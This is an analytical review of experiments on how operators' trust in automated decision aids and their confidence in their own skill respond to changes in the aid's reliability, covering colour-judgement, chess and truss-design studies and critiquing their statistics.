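De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) came closer to that test with a route-planning task that people could do manually or automatically. They varied the errors in the two modes separately, so a participant could have a good automatic planner and bad manual results, or the reverse. This design lets researchers compare the self-confidence of people whose manual results are equally good but whose automatic planners differ in reliability. If their self-confidence differs, the automation's reliability has affected it.

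Frequent errors in automatic mode lowered trust in the planner, as faults had in the pasteurisation plant. Participants also tended to trust their own abilities more than the planner's. According to Gao and Lee, See's operators instead leaned towards automatic control. The equation's bias term therefore probably depends on the task as well as the person. People may feel they know how to plan a route, but few have run a pasteurisation plant. See's plant also started every trial in automatic mode.

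Participants who used the automation first had lower scores for trust minus self-confidence than those who started with manual control. If they followed the confidence-versus-trust rule, those who used the automation first should have been less inclined to choose it later. The difference score can't show whether they trusted the automation less or themselves more.

### Fault management under time pressure

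Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) studied trust and self-confidence in a simulation where operators managed process faults under time pressure. The researchers were interested in adaptive automation, in which control shifts between person and machine as the situation changes. Inagaki explains that such a system might suggest an action, carry it out if the operator approves, or carry it out automatically and inform the operator afterwards. The more automatic options save time in an emergency but leave the operator with less authority.

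In this experiment, trust changed with the automation's reliability, but self-confidence did not. The same three researchers examined trust in more detail in Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*. Trust was high when the automation was reliable and low when it wasn't. It fell when the automation made an error, and also when an operator disagreed with the automation and the automation was right. Those operators evidently didn't treat every disagreement as a sign of their own mistake, as they would have to for disagreements to lower their self-confidence.

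The automation's authority also affected trust. When the automation took safety actions without allowing people to intervene, they continued to trust it if it was completely reliable, but their trust tended to fall if it was highly reliable with occasional errors.

In the 2000 experiment, operators' self-confidence didn't change with the automation's reliability, which supports the own-skill prediction. Ratings can also stay flat because a scale is too crude or because people give the same answer every time, but that seems unlikely here because the ratings did vary with task order. Operators who did the task manually before working with the automation were more confident in their own performance than operators who did it in the opposite order.

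### Whether operators could see their own performance

The three simulations gave operators different opportunities to learn how well they performed without automation. In the pasteurisation plant, this depended on how much they chose to control by hand. If they ran only one pump manually, the output also depended on the other controllers. Operators could judge their manual performance by the output only if they took over completely, and the most likely reason to do so was a fault in the automation. In the route-planning task, each route was planned either manually or automatically, so people could attribute a bad route to themselves or to the planner. In the fault-management experiment, operators did the task by hand at some stage, however reliable their automation was.

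This difference could explain why self-confidence rose during automation faults in See's plant but did not vary with reliability in the fault-management simulation. If people judge themselves by their own manual results, a change in the automation should affect their self-confidence mainly when it changes how much they see of those results. However, the detailed ratings from See's plant come from only six people, and the simulations also differed in other ways, including time pressure and the automation's authority to act.

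People judge a machine against their own performance when they can see both. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 adults chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an aid, chose again and then learned whether their final answer was correct. A correct recommendation raised their trust in the aid more when their own first answer had been wrong. The comparison prediction, however, requires people to judge themselves against the aid, and trust ratings don't measure whether they did.

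The effects of order are harder to explain because they seem to be opposite in the two tasks. In the fault-management simulation, people who started with manual control had higher self-confidence, which should make trust minus self-confidence lower unless trust also rose. In the route-planning task, that difference was lower for people who started with the automation, perhaps because order affected trust more than self-confidence.

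The own-skill prediction also does not explain why operators in the fault-management simulation were less self-confident when they had worked with the automation first. They may have judged their manual work against the automation's performance, but then the most reliable automation should have lowered self-confidence the most, and it did not.

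## Advice experiments in which reliability rises or falls in steps

In the simulated pasteurisation plant, faults in the automation also gave operators more chances to see their own manual performance, so it was hard to separate the effects of the faults and of this experience on self-confidence. An aid that only gives advice reduces this problem, because people judge every case themselves however good the aid is. Heather Neyedli and her colleagues at Dalhousie University in Canada ran four experiments in which they made such an aid better or worse in small steps while participants repeatedly rated both the aid and themselves. These are the most direct tests of whether self-confidence follows reliability, and the two moved in the same direction in only one of the four.

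### The colour task

Participants look at an image made of blue and orange squares and decide which colour there is more of. The split is always 51 to 49, so the difference is hard to see. In the cover story, participants are geologists who judge soil samples by colour, and an automated system recommends an answer for each sample. They follow the stepped schedule described earlier, which has six blocks of 50 trials. The aid's reliability usually rises from 50% to 100% or falls from 100% to 50%, changing by 10 percentage points between blocks. Because there are only two possible answers, a 50% reliable aid is no better than guessing. Every ten trials, participants use sliders to rate their trust in the aid and their confidence in their own abilities.

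In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) used an easier version of the task, with a 52:48 mix and an image that stayed on the screen until the participant answered. Working alone, participants were right about 84% of the time. The researchers also gave them an aid and told them, correctly, that it was right 93% of the time. With its help they were right about 90% of the time, so they would have done better by copying it. People in this kind of task evidently make only partial use of advice, even when they know how good it is.

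### Starting from a coin toss or from perfection

*Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024) reports two of the four experiments. In Experiment 1, 53 people had an aid whose reliability rose from 50% to 100%, and 45 had one whose reliability fell from 100% to 50%. Most were psychology students. The aid's recommendation appeared before the image, which stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary between sites, but they received no outcome feedback.

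Self-confidence changed over the six blocks (p < .001), but the change did not differ detectably between the group whose aid became more reliable and the group whose aid became less reliable (interaction p = .172). The shared change therefore probably came from practice, fatigue or boredom.

Trust fell in both groups. In the group with the deteriorating aid, it rose slightly and then declined after a delay. In the group with the improving aid, it declined steadily and did not recover even in the last block, when the aid was always right. Participants' accuracy followed the aid's reliability in both groups, so people with the improving aid became more accurate even as they trusted it less.

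Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that the improving aid was so poor at the start that people dismissed it, or that they didn't notice it getting better. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid, and pressed a button when they thought the aid had become less reliable. Reliability had to drop by about 10 percentage points for half of them to report it within 40 trials, and by 6 or 7 points for half to report it within 60. A 10-point step in a 50-trial block is therefore large enough for roughly half of people to notice if watching the aid is part of their job. The step would have been harder to notice in the colour task, because watching the aid wasn't part of the job and participants never learned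 the right answers.

However, they experienced five such steps in the same direction, a total change of 50 points. A smaller difference can affect trust when people experience it all at once. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026), 24 people rated a 90% reliable model as more trustworthy than a 60% reliable one.

### An aid that starts at 70%

In Experiment 2, Rittenberg and colleagues gave all 49 participants an aid whose reliability started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust now rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Self-confidence also rose (p < .001).

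This is the only one of the four experiments in which self-confidence changed in the same direction as the aid's reliability, but practice could also have produced the rise, because everyone's aid improved as they gained experience. The researchers used the group with the improving aid from Experiment 1 as the comparison. Self-confidence changed differently over time in the two groups (interaction p = .0001). Both groups completed 300 trials, so this would be good evidence against practice if the groups had differed only in their aid.

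But the researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups. The later participants averaged about 25 years old, compared with 21 for the earlier ones, and fewer of them came from the university's pool of psychology students. They also trusted their 70% reliable aid less in the first block than the earlier participants had trusted a 50% reliable one. If the aid were the only difference between the groups, the later participants should have trusted theirs more. The later group may have contained more people who start out unsure and gain confidence as they get used to a task.

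The shape of the rise in self-confidence is another reason to doubt that the aid's improving reliability caused it. The aid stopped improving after the fourth block, and trust levelled off then, but the researchers describe self-confidence as rising linearly over all six blocks. If the rise did continue to the end, practice explains it better than reliability does, since participants kept gaining experience after the aid had stopped improving. The evidence isn't decisive, because a linear trend can fit data that flatten near the end, and self-confidence may respond to the aid with a delay.

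Averaged over the two groups in this comparison, self-confidence did not change significantly across blocks (p = .342), but it rose in the group that started at 70%, so it probably fell in the group that started at 50%. In Experiment 1, that group's ratings had not differed reliably from those of the group with the deteriorating aid, so the change the two groups shared was probably a decline. People may have lost confidence in their ability as they worked on a tedious, difficult task with no feedback on their performance.

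Self-confidence rose in Experiment 2, but probably not because results improved. The group's accuracy fluctuated between 80% and 85% without a consistent trend, and participants couldn't see their scores. In Experiment 1, the group with the improving aid became more accurate while its self-confidence apparently fell. Neither pattern matches what the joint-results prediction implies for people who know their scores.

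Accuracy stayed flat in Experiment 2, which also suggests that rising trust did not lead people to rely much more on the aid. Anyone who copied the aid in the last three blocks would have scored 100%. People who adopted the aid's answer in half of all disagreements would have gained 15 percentage points as its reliability rose from 70% to 100%, according to the formula for aided accuracy given earlier.

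### The 70% threshold

Rittenberg and colleagues chose 70% because a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon had concluded that aids need to be about that reliable to improve people's performance. They recommend that designers of systems that will improve with use wait until the system is about 70% reliable before giving it to people, though they say the figure may depend on the application. In an experiment by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, 70% accuracy also seemed to separate systems that gained people's trust from those that lost it.

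The 70% threshold probably isn't general, because an aid's usefulness depends on how accurate the person is without it. Copying a 70% reliable aid would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 60% of the time by 10 percentage points, but would lower the accuracy of someone as good as Bartlett and McCarley's average participant by 14. People can also benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are by following it only when they are unsure of their own answer.

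In Experiment 1, the improving aid reached 70% reliability in the third block but trust continued to fall, so reaching that level is not enough to restore trust. If the two groups of participants are comparable, people's early experience of an aid affects their trust for at least several hundred trials, and releasing a poor system early could do harm beyond the errors it makes at the time. Participants in Experiment 2 started with lower trust, which makes the comparison uncertain but counts against the explanation that they were simply more trusting.

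### When self-confidence is high, trust follows reliability more closely

In both of their experiments, Rittenberg and colleagues found that reliability influenced trust more when self-confidence was higher. This suggests that higher self-confidence may also go with a better sense of when to use the aid, whereas under the confidence-versus-trust rule, self-confidence only competes with trust and makes people less likely to use the aid. Consistent with this finding, Williams and colleagues found that trust predicted the use of automation better when self-confidence was high.

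One plausible reason is that people who are good at a task have a better standard for judging the aid. Without outcome feedback, they mainly have to go by how often the aid agrees with them. Suppose the aid's accuracy improves from 50% to 100% and its errors are unrelated to the person's. The rate of agreement will rise from 50% to 90% for someone who is right 90% of the time, but only to 60% for someone who is right 60% of the time. The more accurate person therefore sees a change four times as large. If confident participants were also more accurate, their trust should have followed reliability more closely for this reason alone.

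Differences in how people use sliders could also produce an association between self-confidence and responsive trust, even if everyone understood the aid equally well. Some participants may have left both sliders near the middle throughout, so their self-confidence ratings would be middling and their trust ratings would hardly change. Others may have moved both sliders over a wider range. Rittenberg and colleagues report that the self-confidence ratings may have clustered near the centre of the scale. To find out whether self-confidence itself matters, researchers would have to change it, for example by giving some participants easier practice images.

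Better-calibrated trust may not improve performance much. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) used an aid whose reliability rose or fell in 5-percentage-point steps between 80% and 95%. How closely people's trust matched the aid's reliability had little relation to how well they performed or how many of the aid's failures they detected.

But calibration could do little to improve decisions in that range, because a participant who is right 75% of the time alone should follow the aid whether it is 80% or 95% reliable. Calibration matters more when the aid's reliability crosses the person's own accuracy, as it probably did for most participants in the colour task. Merritt and colleagues did not report trust separately for rising and falling reliability, so we can't tell from their experiment whether trust recovers when an aid improves.

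### Answering before seeing the advice

Rittenberg and colleagues couldn't calculate a switch rate because their participants answered only once per trial, with the recommendation already on the screen. Holland and colleagues asked for an answer both before and after the recommendation, so they could calculate one. They recruited 139 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

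The researchers then excluded everyone who got fewer than 170 of their 300 first answers (56.7%) right. Someone who guessed on every trial would reach that score only about 1% of the time, so the rule effectively removes people who weren't trying. It probably also removed some who tried but found the task too hard. The rule excluded 42% of those recruited and left 80 participants, 40 in each group.

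Self-confidence stayed at about 80 on the 100-point slider across the six blocks (p = .99), with no detectable difference between the groups in how it changed (interaction p = .41). The accuracy of first answers did not diverge between the groups either (p = .38). The aid apparently affected neither people's unaided skill nor their opinion of that skill, which is consistent with the own-skill prediction. Trust also stayed flat in both groups (interaction p = .74), which that prediction does not explain.

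The switch rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block in the group with the improving aid, or roughly 10 points over the five steps. It fell by about 3 points per block in the group with the deteriorating aid, or roughly 15 points over the same steps. Neither slope was statistically significant alone (p = .15 and p = .05), but the difference between them was (interaction p < .001). The direction of these changes fits Schuler's meta-analysis, in which people acted on alarms more often when a larger share of the alarms were correct.

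Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust. People can follow a better aid more often without trusting it more or knowing when it is right, even if their beliefs and habits stay the same. They are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones, and so more willing to give up the wrong ones. When the aid improves, a larger share of disagreements occur on trials where the person is wrong, so people would accept its advice in a larger share of them.

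Take the person from the earlier example, who is right 65% of the time. Suppose they switch in 45% of disagreements when their first answer was wrong and in 30% when it was right. With a 50% reliable aid, their first answer is wrong in 35% of disagreements, and they switch in about 35% of all disagreements. With a perfect aid, their first answer is wrong in every disagreement, so they switch in 45%. The switch rate rises by about 10 points, close to the rise in the experiment, although this person hasn't noticed any change in the aid.

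Researchers could test this explanation by calculating the switch rate separately for trials where the first answer was right and trials where it was wrong. If both rates stay flat as the aid improves, only the mix of disagreements has changed. If both rise, people have become more willing to follow the aid in a way that trust ratings don't capture.

### Outcome feedback on every trial

Holland and colleagues suggested adding outcome feedback, and Holland and Neyedli did so with another 80 people from Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the image and then the recommendation, chose whether to agree with it, and then learned the true answer. The researchers expected trust to follow reliability. They expected self-confidence to change in the early blocks, as people found out how accurate they were, and then level out.

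Self-confidence was similar in the two groups and did not change over the blocks. Trust did not change either, but it was higher throughout in the group that started with the reliable aid. That group still trusted its aid more in the last block, when its aid was right half the time and the other group's was always right. Both groups had received feedback after every trial on whether the aid was right.

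Accuracy followed the aid's reliability in both groups, and more steeply in the group whose aid deteriorated. In the formula for aided accuracy, a steeper slope means a higher switch rate. This supports Holland and Neyedli's view that people who start with a good aid become complacent and keep relying on it as it gets worse. The evidence is indirect because the experiment did not record what people would have answered without the aid.

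#### The degrees of freedom

Holland and Neyedli describe their analysis as repeated-measures, but the error degrees of freedom they report for the difference in trust between groups don't match a standard analysis of that kind. Error degrees of freedom reflect how many independent pieces of information the researchers have for estimating random variation. Two ratings by the same person aren't independent, so a standard repeated-measures analysis of 80 people in two groups has 78. Holland and colleagues report 78 for the same design, while Holland and Neyedli report 452.

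A simple regression would have 452 degrees of freedom if it treated the six block averages from each of 76 people as unrelated observations. That makes 456 observations, minus four for the quantities estimated (a baseline, the effect of group, the effect of reliability and the interaction between the two). The figure of 76 assumes that four participants were left out, which the paper doesn't mention, so the number may have arisen another way. But it is difficult to get 452 from an analysis that takes account of who gave which rating.

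If the analysis did ignore this, it exaggerated the evidence for a difference between the groups, because it treated a person who gave nearly the same trust rating in all six blocks as six people who agreed. In the worst case, where each person's ratings are identical, the reported F statistic of 28.1 is six times too large. The corrected F would be about 4.7, with a p-value of about .03 instead of less than .001. The difference in trust would still be statistically significant at the usual .05 level, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

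The same mistake makes changes over time harder to detect, which matters more for self-confidence. Some people always rate themselves at 90 and others at 50. A correct analysis compares each person's ratings with their own earlier ones, so these stable differences do not affect the result. An analysis that ignores which ratings came from the same person counts the differences as random variation. If they account for 80% of the variation in ratings, the F statistic for a change over blocks is a fifth of its correct size. A modest shift in self-confidence could therefore have gone undetected.

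The paper also doesn't report a test of whether self-confidence changed differently in the two groups. It reports no effect of group or block, but both results could occur even if reliability affected every participant's self-confidence. For example, if self-confidence rose from 75 to 85 in the group with the improving aid and fell from 85 to 75 in the other, both groups would average 80 over the experiment, and the average across groups would be 80 in every block. Only a test of the interaction between group and block would detect the change. Holland and Neyedli could settle both problems by reanalysing the ratings they already have.

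### The four experiments compared

| | Rittenberg and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Rittenberg and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Holland and colleagues | Holland and Neyedli |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 98, mostly students | 49, mostly students | 80 online workers | 80 online workers |
| Aid's reliability | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | 70% to 100%, then steady | 50% to 100%, or the reverse | 50% to 100%, or the reverse |
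| When advice appeared | Before the image | Before the image | After a first answer | After the image, before the answer |
| Outcome feedback | No | No | No | Every trial |
| Self-confidence | Changed over blocks, with no detectable difference between groups | Rose | Flat | Flat, but no interaction reported |
| Trust | Fell in both groups | Rose, then levelled off | Flat | Flat, but higher if the aid started reliable |
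| Final accuracy | Followed the aid | No consistent trend | Followed the aid | Followed the aid |
| Switch rate | Not measured | Not measured | Diverged between groups | Not measured |

### Why the results might differ

Self-confidence was also steady when Holland and Neyedli's participants saw the advice before answering. In Rittenberg and colleagues' Experiment 1 the advice came even earlier, and self-confidence didn't differ detectably between an improving and a deteriorating aid. These results weaken one possible explanation, that answering before seeing the advice keeps self-confidence steady. If, as Holland and colleagues suggest, answering first changes how people see the advice, it might also remind them on every trial that their judgement is separate from the aid's.

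The timing of the advice doesn't easily explain the flat trust ratings either. Yang and colleagues also asked participants to answer before and after the advice, but trust in their experiment changed from trial to trial, and changed more after the aid failed. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier evidence that people rely on an aid about as much whether its cue comes before or after the image.

Holland and Neyedli propose that feedback kept trust stable, because trust had fallen in Rittenberg and colleagues' Experiment 1, which gave no feedback. But trust also stayed flat in Holland and colleagues' experiment, which gave none either. None of the four experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so they can't isolate its effect. In Wiczorek and Meyer's alarm experiment, confidence rose only when participants had both feedback and the better system. This suggests that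 feedback can matter, although participants may have been rating the system's abilities as well as their own.

Whether the participants were students or online workers matches the results better than timing or feedback does. Ratings changed over the session in both experiments with students and stayed flat in both with online workers. Workers who want to finish quickly have little reason to think about a slider they have already seen twenty times, and many of those Holland and colleagues recruited performed no better than guessing. Inattention could explain why the workers' trust was as flat as their self-confidence. It can't be the whole explanation, since those who remained in the analysis did well enough on the task and their switch rates changed with the aid. But in the one experiment that compared an improving aid with a worsening one, the students' ratings changed in a similar way for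 both.

Small samples may also explain the flat results. With 40 people in each group, a simple comparison of how much each group's self-confidence changed has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. If the standard deviation of individual changes is 15 points, that is a difference of 9 or 10 points, such as a gain of 5 in one group and a loss of 5 in the other. Smaller effects would often go undetected. The researchers' interaction test can be even less sensitive, because it detects any difference in pattern over six blocks, not specifically a steady divergence.

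Small samples are less likely to hide a large effect. The inspector in the earlier example kept following a poor aid because their self-confidence had dropped by 20 points. If most people's self-confidence fell that much when an aid's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%, and rose as much when an aid improved, the two groups would have moved 40 points apart. The experiments with both an improving and a deteriorating aid were large enough to detect that easily, even allowing for the statistical problems in Holland and Neyedli's analysis. A shift of 5 points would matter only when the aid and the person are almost equally good, and choosing the wrong one then makes little difference.

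Gradual changes in an aid's reliability may therefore have little effect on people's confidence in their own ability, at least over 300 trials of a simple task. This is the own-skill prediction, and Holland and colleagues' finding that unaided accuracy was also unaffected supports it. But a failing aid might also make some people feel more capable by comparison and lead others to doubt themselves because it keeps disagreeing with them, and these effects could cancel out in the average. Adding a group whose aid never changed would help to distinguish these possibilities. If the effects are canceling out, individual self-confidence ratings should vary more in the groups with changing aids than in the group with the steady one, even though all the averages stay flat.

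## Experiments comparing good and poor aids: does the operator take the blame?

In the colour task, where an aid changed in small steps, people's self-confidence changed little. But Rittenberg and colleagues cite two studies as finding that self-confidence falls when automation becomes less reliable. They also cite one of these, Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang (2001), *Automated diagnostic aids*, as finding that self-confidence rises when reliability increases. Practice can't easily explain changes in both directions. However, Rittenberg and colleagues report the directions of the changes but not their size.

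### Chess with a good and a poor adviser

The other study, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Leah Chong and colleagues, 2022), is a chess experiment. *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes its method in full. One hundred people who knew the rules of chess each worked through 30 puzzles with an AI adviser. For half of them, the AI gave good advice 80% of the time on the first 20 puzzles and 20% of the time on the last 10. The other half had the poor AI first and the good one afterwards. Good advice was the best available move according to the chess program Stockfish. Bad advice was the seventh-best move, and the researchers made sure it was always disadvantageous.

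On each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final move. They then learned whether the final move was advantageous. Finally, they answered "How good are you in making good chess moves?" and a matching question about the AI, each on a five-point scale. The researchers also scored participants' first moves, but did not show them those scores.

Participants earned 5 points for a good final move, lost 5 for a bad one, and won a prize if they finished with more than 40. Copying every suggestion would have left them with 30 points if the AI started out good and −30 if it started out poor, so they had a reason to judge the advice for themselves.

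*Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research project, reports that the poor AI lowered people's self-confidence, and that self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject suggestions. Colombatto and colleagues cite the study as evidence that self-confidence may affect reliance more than confidence in the AI does.

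### How misplaced blame could increase reliance on a poor aid

Chong and her colleagues explain these results by saying that people blame themselves instead of the AI when they accept a bad suggestion and the move turns out badly. Their self-confidence falls, so they accept more of the AI's suggestions, most of which are bad.

A hypothetical example shows how this could happen. Suppose a player would find a good move on half the puzzles without the AI, and switches to the AI's move half the time when it differs from their own. Suppose also that the player's errors are unrelated to the AI's, and that when both are wrong, they have picked different bad moves. The table shows how many times in 20 puzzles the player would learn that their final move was bad.

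| Bad final moves in 20 puzzles | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Player kept their own move | 5 | 5 |
| Player adopted the AI's move | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 7 | 13 |

The player's own moves fail five times with either AI, so all the extra failures with the poor AI come from accepted suggestions. A player who blames the AI for those failures blames themselves for no more failures with the poor AI than with the good one, while a player who takes the blame for every failure blames themselves for almost twice as many with the poor AI.

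If self-doubt then leads the player to accept the poor AI's move in three-quarters of disagreements instead of half, the number of bad moves rises from 13 to 14 or 15. These bad moves could lower the player's self-confidence further and lead the player to accept more bad advice.

However, each time an accepted suggestion fails, the player also learns that the AI was wrong. Under the confidence-versus-trust rule, they will use the poor AI more only if their self-confidence falls further than their trust in it. The cycle is therefore more likely when people's choices depend mostly on their self-confidence, as Chong and her colleagues concluded the chess players' choices did.

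### Which parts of the explanation the data support

Researchers can observe some parts of this process directly in the experiment. The data include every suggestion and final move, so researchers can count how often people accepted bad advice. By design, accepting it always led to a bad result. The self-confidence ratings can show whether people then thought less of their own play.

Chong and colleagues, however, inferred self-blame by fitting a mathematical model to how participants' confidence changed after different experiences. They did not ask participants whom they blamed for a bad move, so the estimates of self-blame depend on the model's assumptions.

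The evidence that self-doubt increased reliance is also indirect. Participants rated themselves after each puzzle and before the next decision, which makes it less likely that the decision caused the rating. But the researchers didn't change anyone's self-confidence independently of the AI. A run of hard puzzles may lower a player's confidence and separately lead them to accept more advice.

Even if participants did blame themselves, they may have been partly right. Recognising a bad move is a chess skill, and a strong player would have rejected many of the AI's bad suggestions. Participants needed this skill far more often with the poor AI than with the good one. A player who kept accepting bad moves could reasonably conclude that they were worse at chess than they had thought.

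Self-confidence could also fall without operators blaming themselves, because a poor AI disagrees with them more often. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants became more confident in a decision when an AI agreed with their first answer and less confident when it disagreed. The drop seemed to be larger among people who kept their own answer than among those who adopted the AI's. The invented chess player would agree with the good AI on at most 8 of 20 puzzles, and with the poor one on at most 2. If each disagreement makes the player a little less sure of themselves, the poor AI will lower their self-confidence whatever the results.

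The chess data are public, so researchers could test these explanations against each other. If disagreement is the cause, self-confidence should tend to fall even when players reject the AI's suggestion and their own move proves good. If misplaced blame is the cause, self-confidence should fall mainly after bad moves, and about as much after the AI's bad moves as after the player's own.

### Whether people blame themselves for a computer's mistakes

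Studies that asked people directly about blame or responsibility have produced conflicting results. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), participants imagined processing bank loans with a teammate. The team made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and it was unclear who had caused it. Participants took more responsibility when the teammate was an AI system than when it was a human. In the first experiment, with 302 people, the averages were 48 and 41 on a 100-point scale. The gap was about 10 points in two later experiments that also asked people about their own responsibility. The researchers argue that people see an AI system as having less autonomy than a human colleague, and so hold the human member of the team responsible.

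In another scenario study, *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), people felt less self-blame after following a wrong suggestion from a computer than after following one from a person. The researchers found no significant difference in the other negative emotions they measured, and they describe the work as preliminary.

The two results may differ because Nyilasy and colleagues left the cause of the mistake unclear, whereas the 2019 participants knew that the suggestion was wrong. Similarly, the chess players learned from the message about an accepted suggestion that the AI's move was bad, which makes self-blame somewhat less likely in their experiment.

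But neither study compared good computer advice with bad. People might blame themselves less for following a computer than for following a person, but still enough to lose confidence. They can also feel responsible for a mistake without concluding that they lack skill. A loan officer may regret not checking an AI system's recommendation and still believe they are good at assessing loans.

### The same design with an engineering task

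Chong's group also ran an experiment in which 100 mechanical engineering students worked on trusses, frameworks of connected bars like those that support roofs and bridges. On each problem, the students tried to choose the change that would most improve the truss's strength for its weight. *Are Confident Designers Good Teammates to Artificial Intelligence?* (Chong, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2022) analyses the first 20 problems. The AI's accuracy followed the same schedule as in the chess study, and participants received the same kind of feedback. The self-confidence question was also the same, except that it asked about designing trusses.

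Here the quality of the AI hardly affected self-confidence before the switch. On a scale from 0 ("very bad") to 1 ("very good"), average self-confidence fell from 0.49 before the first problem to 0.43 on problems 16 to 20 with the good AI, and from 0.47 to 0.39 with the poor AI. The fall was only 0.02 larger with the poor AI, and neighbouring answers on the scale are 0.25 apart.

In a Carnegie Mellon University study, participants' self-confidence fell after the AI's accuracy changed at problem 20, whether the AI had become better or worse. This result fits none of the four predictions. The unexpected change may have unsettled participants in both groups. But their ratings were already drifting downwards before it, and no group had an AI whose accuracy stayed the same, so the later fall could just be the same drift continuing.

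The truss experiment also gives less reason to expect a cycle of self-blame. Participants' confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly, and that confidence affected whether they accepted its suggestions. Losing trust in the AI could therefore limit how much of its bad advice they took, even if they also doubted themselves.

In the truss data, participants with lower self-confidence relied more on the poor AI, but there was no significant relationship with the good AI. The correlation for the poor AI is consistent with the cycle, but it compares different people and was already present early in the session. It could mean that people who started out unsure of themselves accepted more advice, rather than that bad advice had made them unsure.

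Similarly, more skilled participants were more confident when they had the good AI, but mostly not when they had the poor one. This was probably because the groups differed by chance at the start, since the correlation between self-confidence and skill in the poor-AI group began negative and became more positive as people worked with the AI. The result therefore doesn't show that the poor AI distorted people's view of their own skill.

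Chong and colleagues also conclude that the truss designers were overconfident, in which case a modest loss of self-confidence would have made their self-ratings more accurate. They compare the self-confidence ratings with average scores for unassisted decisions, which they convert to 0.18 and 0.17 on the same 0-to-1 scale. But the original averages were −36 and −34 on a scale from −100 to 100, which correspond to 0.32 and 0.33, so participants were right on about a third of the problems. The gap between confidence and skill is therefore much smaller than it appears. It is also hard to interpret, because someone who rates their ability as "neutral" isn't claiming to be right half the time.

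### False alarms in mine detection

In the mine-detection experiment in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, 70 novices searched sonar images of the seafloor with two equally reliable versions of an aid, one of which gave more false alarms. Participants were less confident in their own abilities after using that version than after the second of their two unaided blocks.

This result doesn't show that false alarms lower self-confidence, because participants' confidence didn't differ significantly between the two versions of the aid. Telling people the false-alarm rate in advance made no significant difference to their confidence either.

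Misplaced blame is also an unlikely explanation. Participants received no feedback in these blocks, so they did not know which of their decisions were wrong. They were slightly worse at distinguishing mines from other objects with the high-false-alarm aid than in the second unaided block, so their lower confidence may have been accurate. On average, they were right 82% of the time with that aid and 84% of the time in that unaided block. Confidence was lowest in the first unaided block, when participants were right only 70% of the time, so experience with the task probably affected confidence more than the aid did.

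### Advice that people could check

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues found that a more reliable aid improved people's decisions but did not make them more confident in those decisions. In the experiment, 193 people chose which of two uninhabited vehicles to send on each of 120 missions, and an aid recommended one of the two. The aid was 65% reliable throughout for some participants and 90% reliable throughout for others.

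Participants rated their confidence in each choice before learning whether it was right. They could check the aid's reasoning against a map and a list of the vehicles' capabilities, so their confidence may have depended more on that check than on the aid's record. They then received separate feedback on whether the aid had recommended the right vehicle, whether its information was accurate and whether their own choice was correct, which would have made it hard to mistake the aid's errors for their own.

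The two aids may also have differed less in the quality of their advice than in their reliability figures. Gegoff and colleagues counted the aid as unreliable whenever its information was inaccurate, even if it recommended the right vehicle. The 65% reliable aid could therefore have recommended the right vehicle on more than 65% of missions.

### What might explain the different results

| Experiment | Aid's accuracy | Outcome feedback | What people rated | Confidence with the poorer aid |
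|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chong and colleagues, chess | 80% or 20%, switched after 20 puzzles | On the final move | Their ability | Lower |
| Chong and colleagues, trusses | 80% or 20%, switched after 20 problems | On the final decision | Their ability | Almost the same before the switch |
| Gegoff and colleagues | 90% or 65%, fixed | On the aid and the person separately | Each decision | No different |
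| Wiczorek and Meyer | 90% or 70%, fixed | For half the participants | Decisions in the last block | Lower |

Large differences in reliability are easier to notice. The chess AI gave two bad suggestions in ten at its best and eight in ten at its worst, whereas each step in the colour task added only one error in ten. Tan and colleagues also found that people were less likely to report a small drop in reliability if their aid had started at 90%. But the size of the difference can't be the whole explanation, because the truss experiment used the same accuracy levels as the chess experiment and found almost no difference in self-confidence before the switch.

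Since the chess and truss experiments were so similar, the different results probably come from the tasks, the participants or chance. Task difficulty doesn't directly change how much a bad aid lowers accuracy. According to the formula for aided accuracy, replacing an 80% accurate aid with a 20% accurate one lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points for a person who switches in half of disagreements, however skilled they are. Difficulty could still matter if it makes bad advice harder to recognise, because people would accept more of it. It could also change what people conclude from a failure. An engineering student who fails on two-thirds of the problems alone may conclude little from a few more failures, whereas a chess player who expected to do well may conclude more.

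Feedback seems likely to matter because people can't blame themselves for failures they don't know about. In Wiczorek and Meyer's alarm experiment, students with the better system were more confident than those with the poorer one, by 0.7 points on the five-point scale with feedback and by 0.2 points without it. However, the difference between these two gaps was not statistically significant, so the true gap could be the same with or without feedback.

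The content of the feedback may matter as much as whether people receive it. The chess players learned only how their final move had turned out, so after accepting bad advice they couldn't tell whether their own first choice would have been better. Researchers could repeat the experiment and also tell half the players how their first choice would have turned out. If the poor AI lowers self-confidence because people blame themselves for its mistakes, it should lower those players' self-confidence less.

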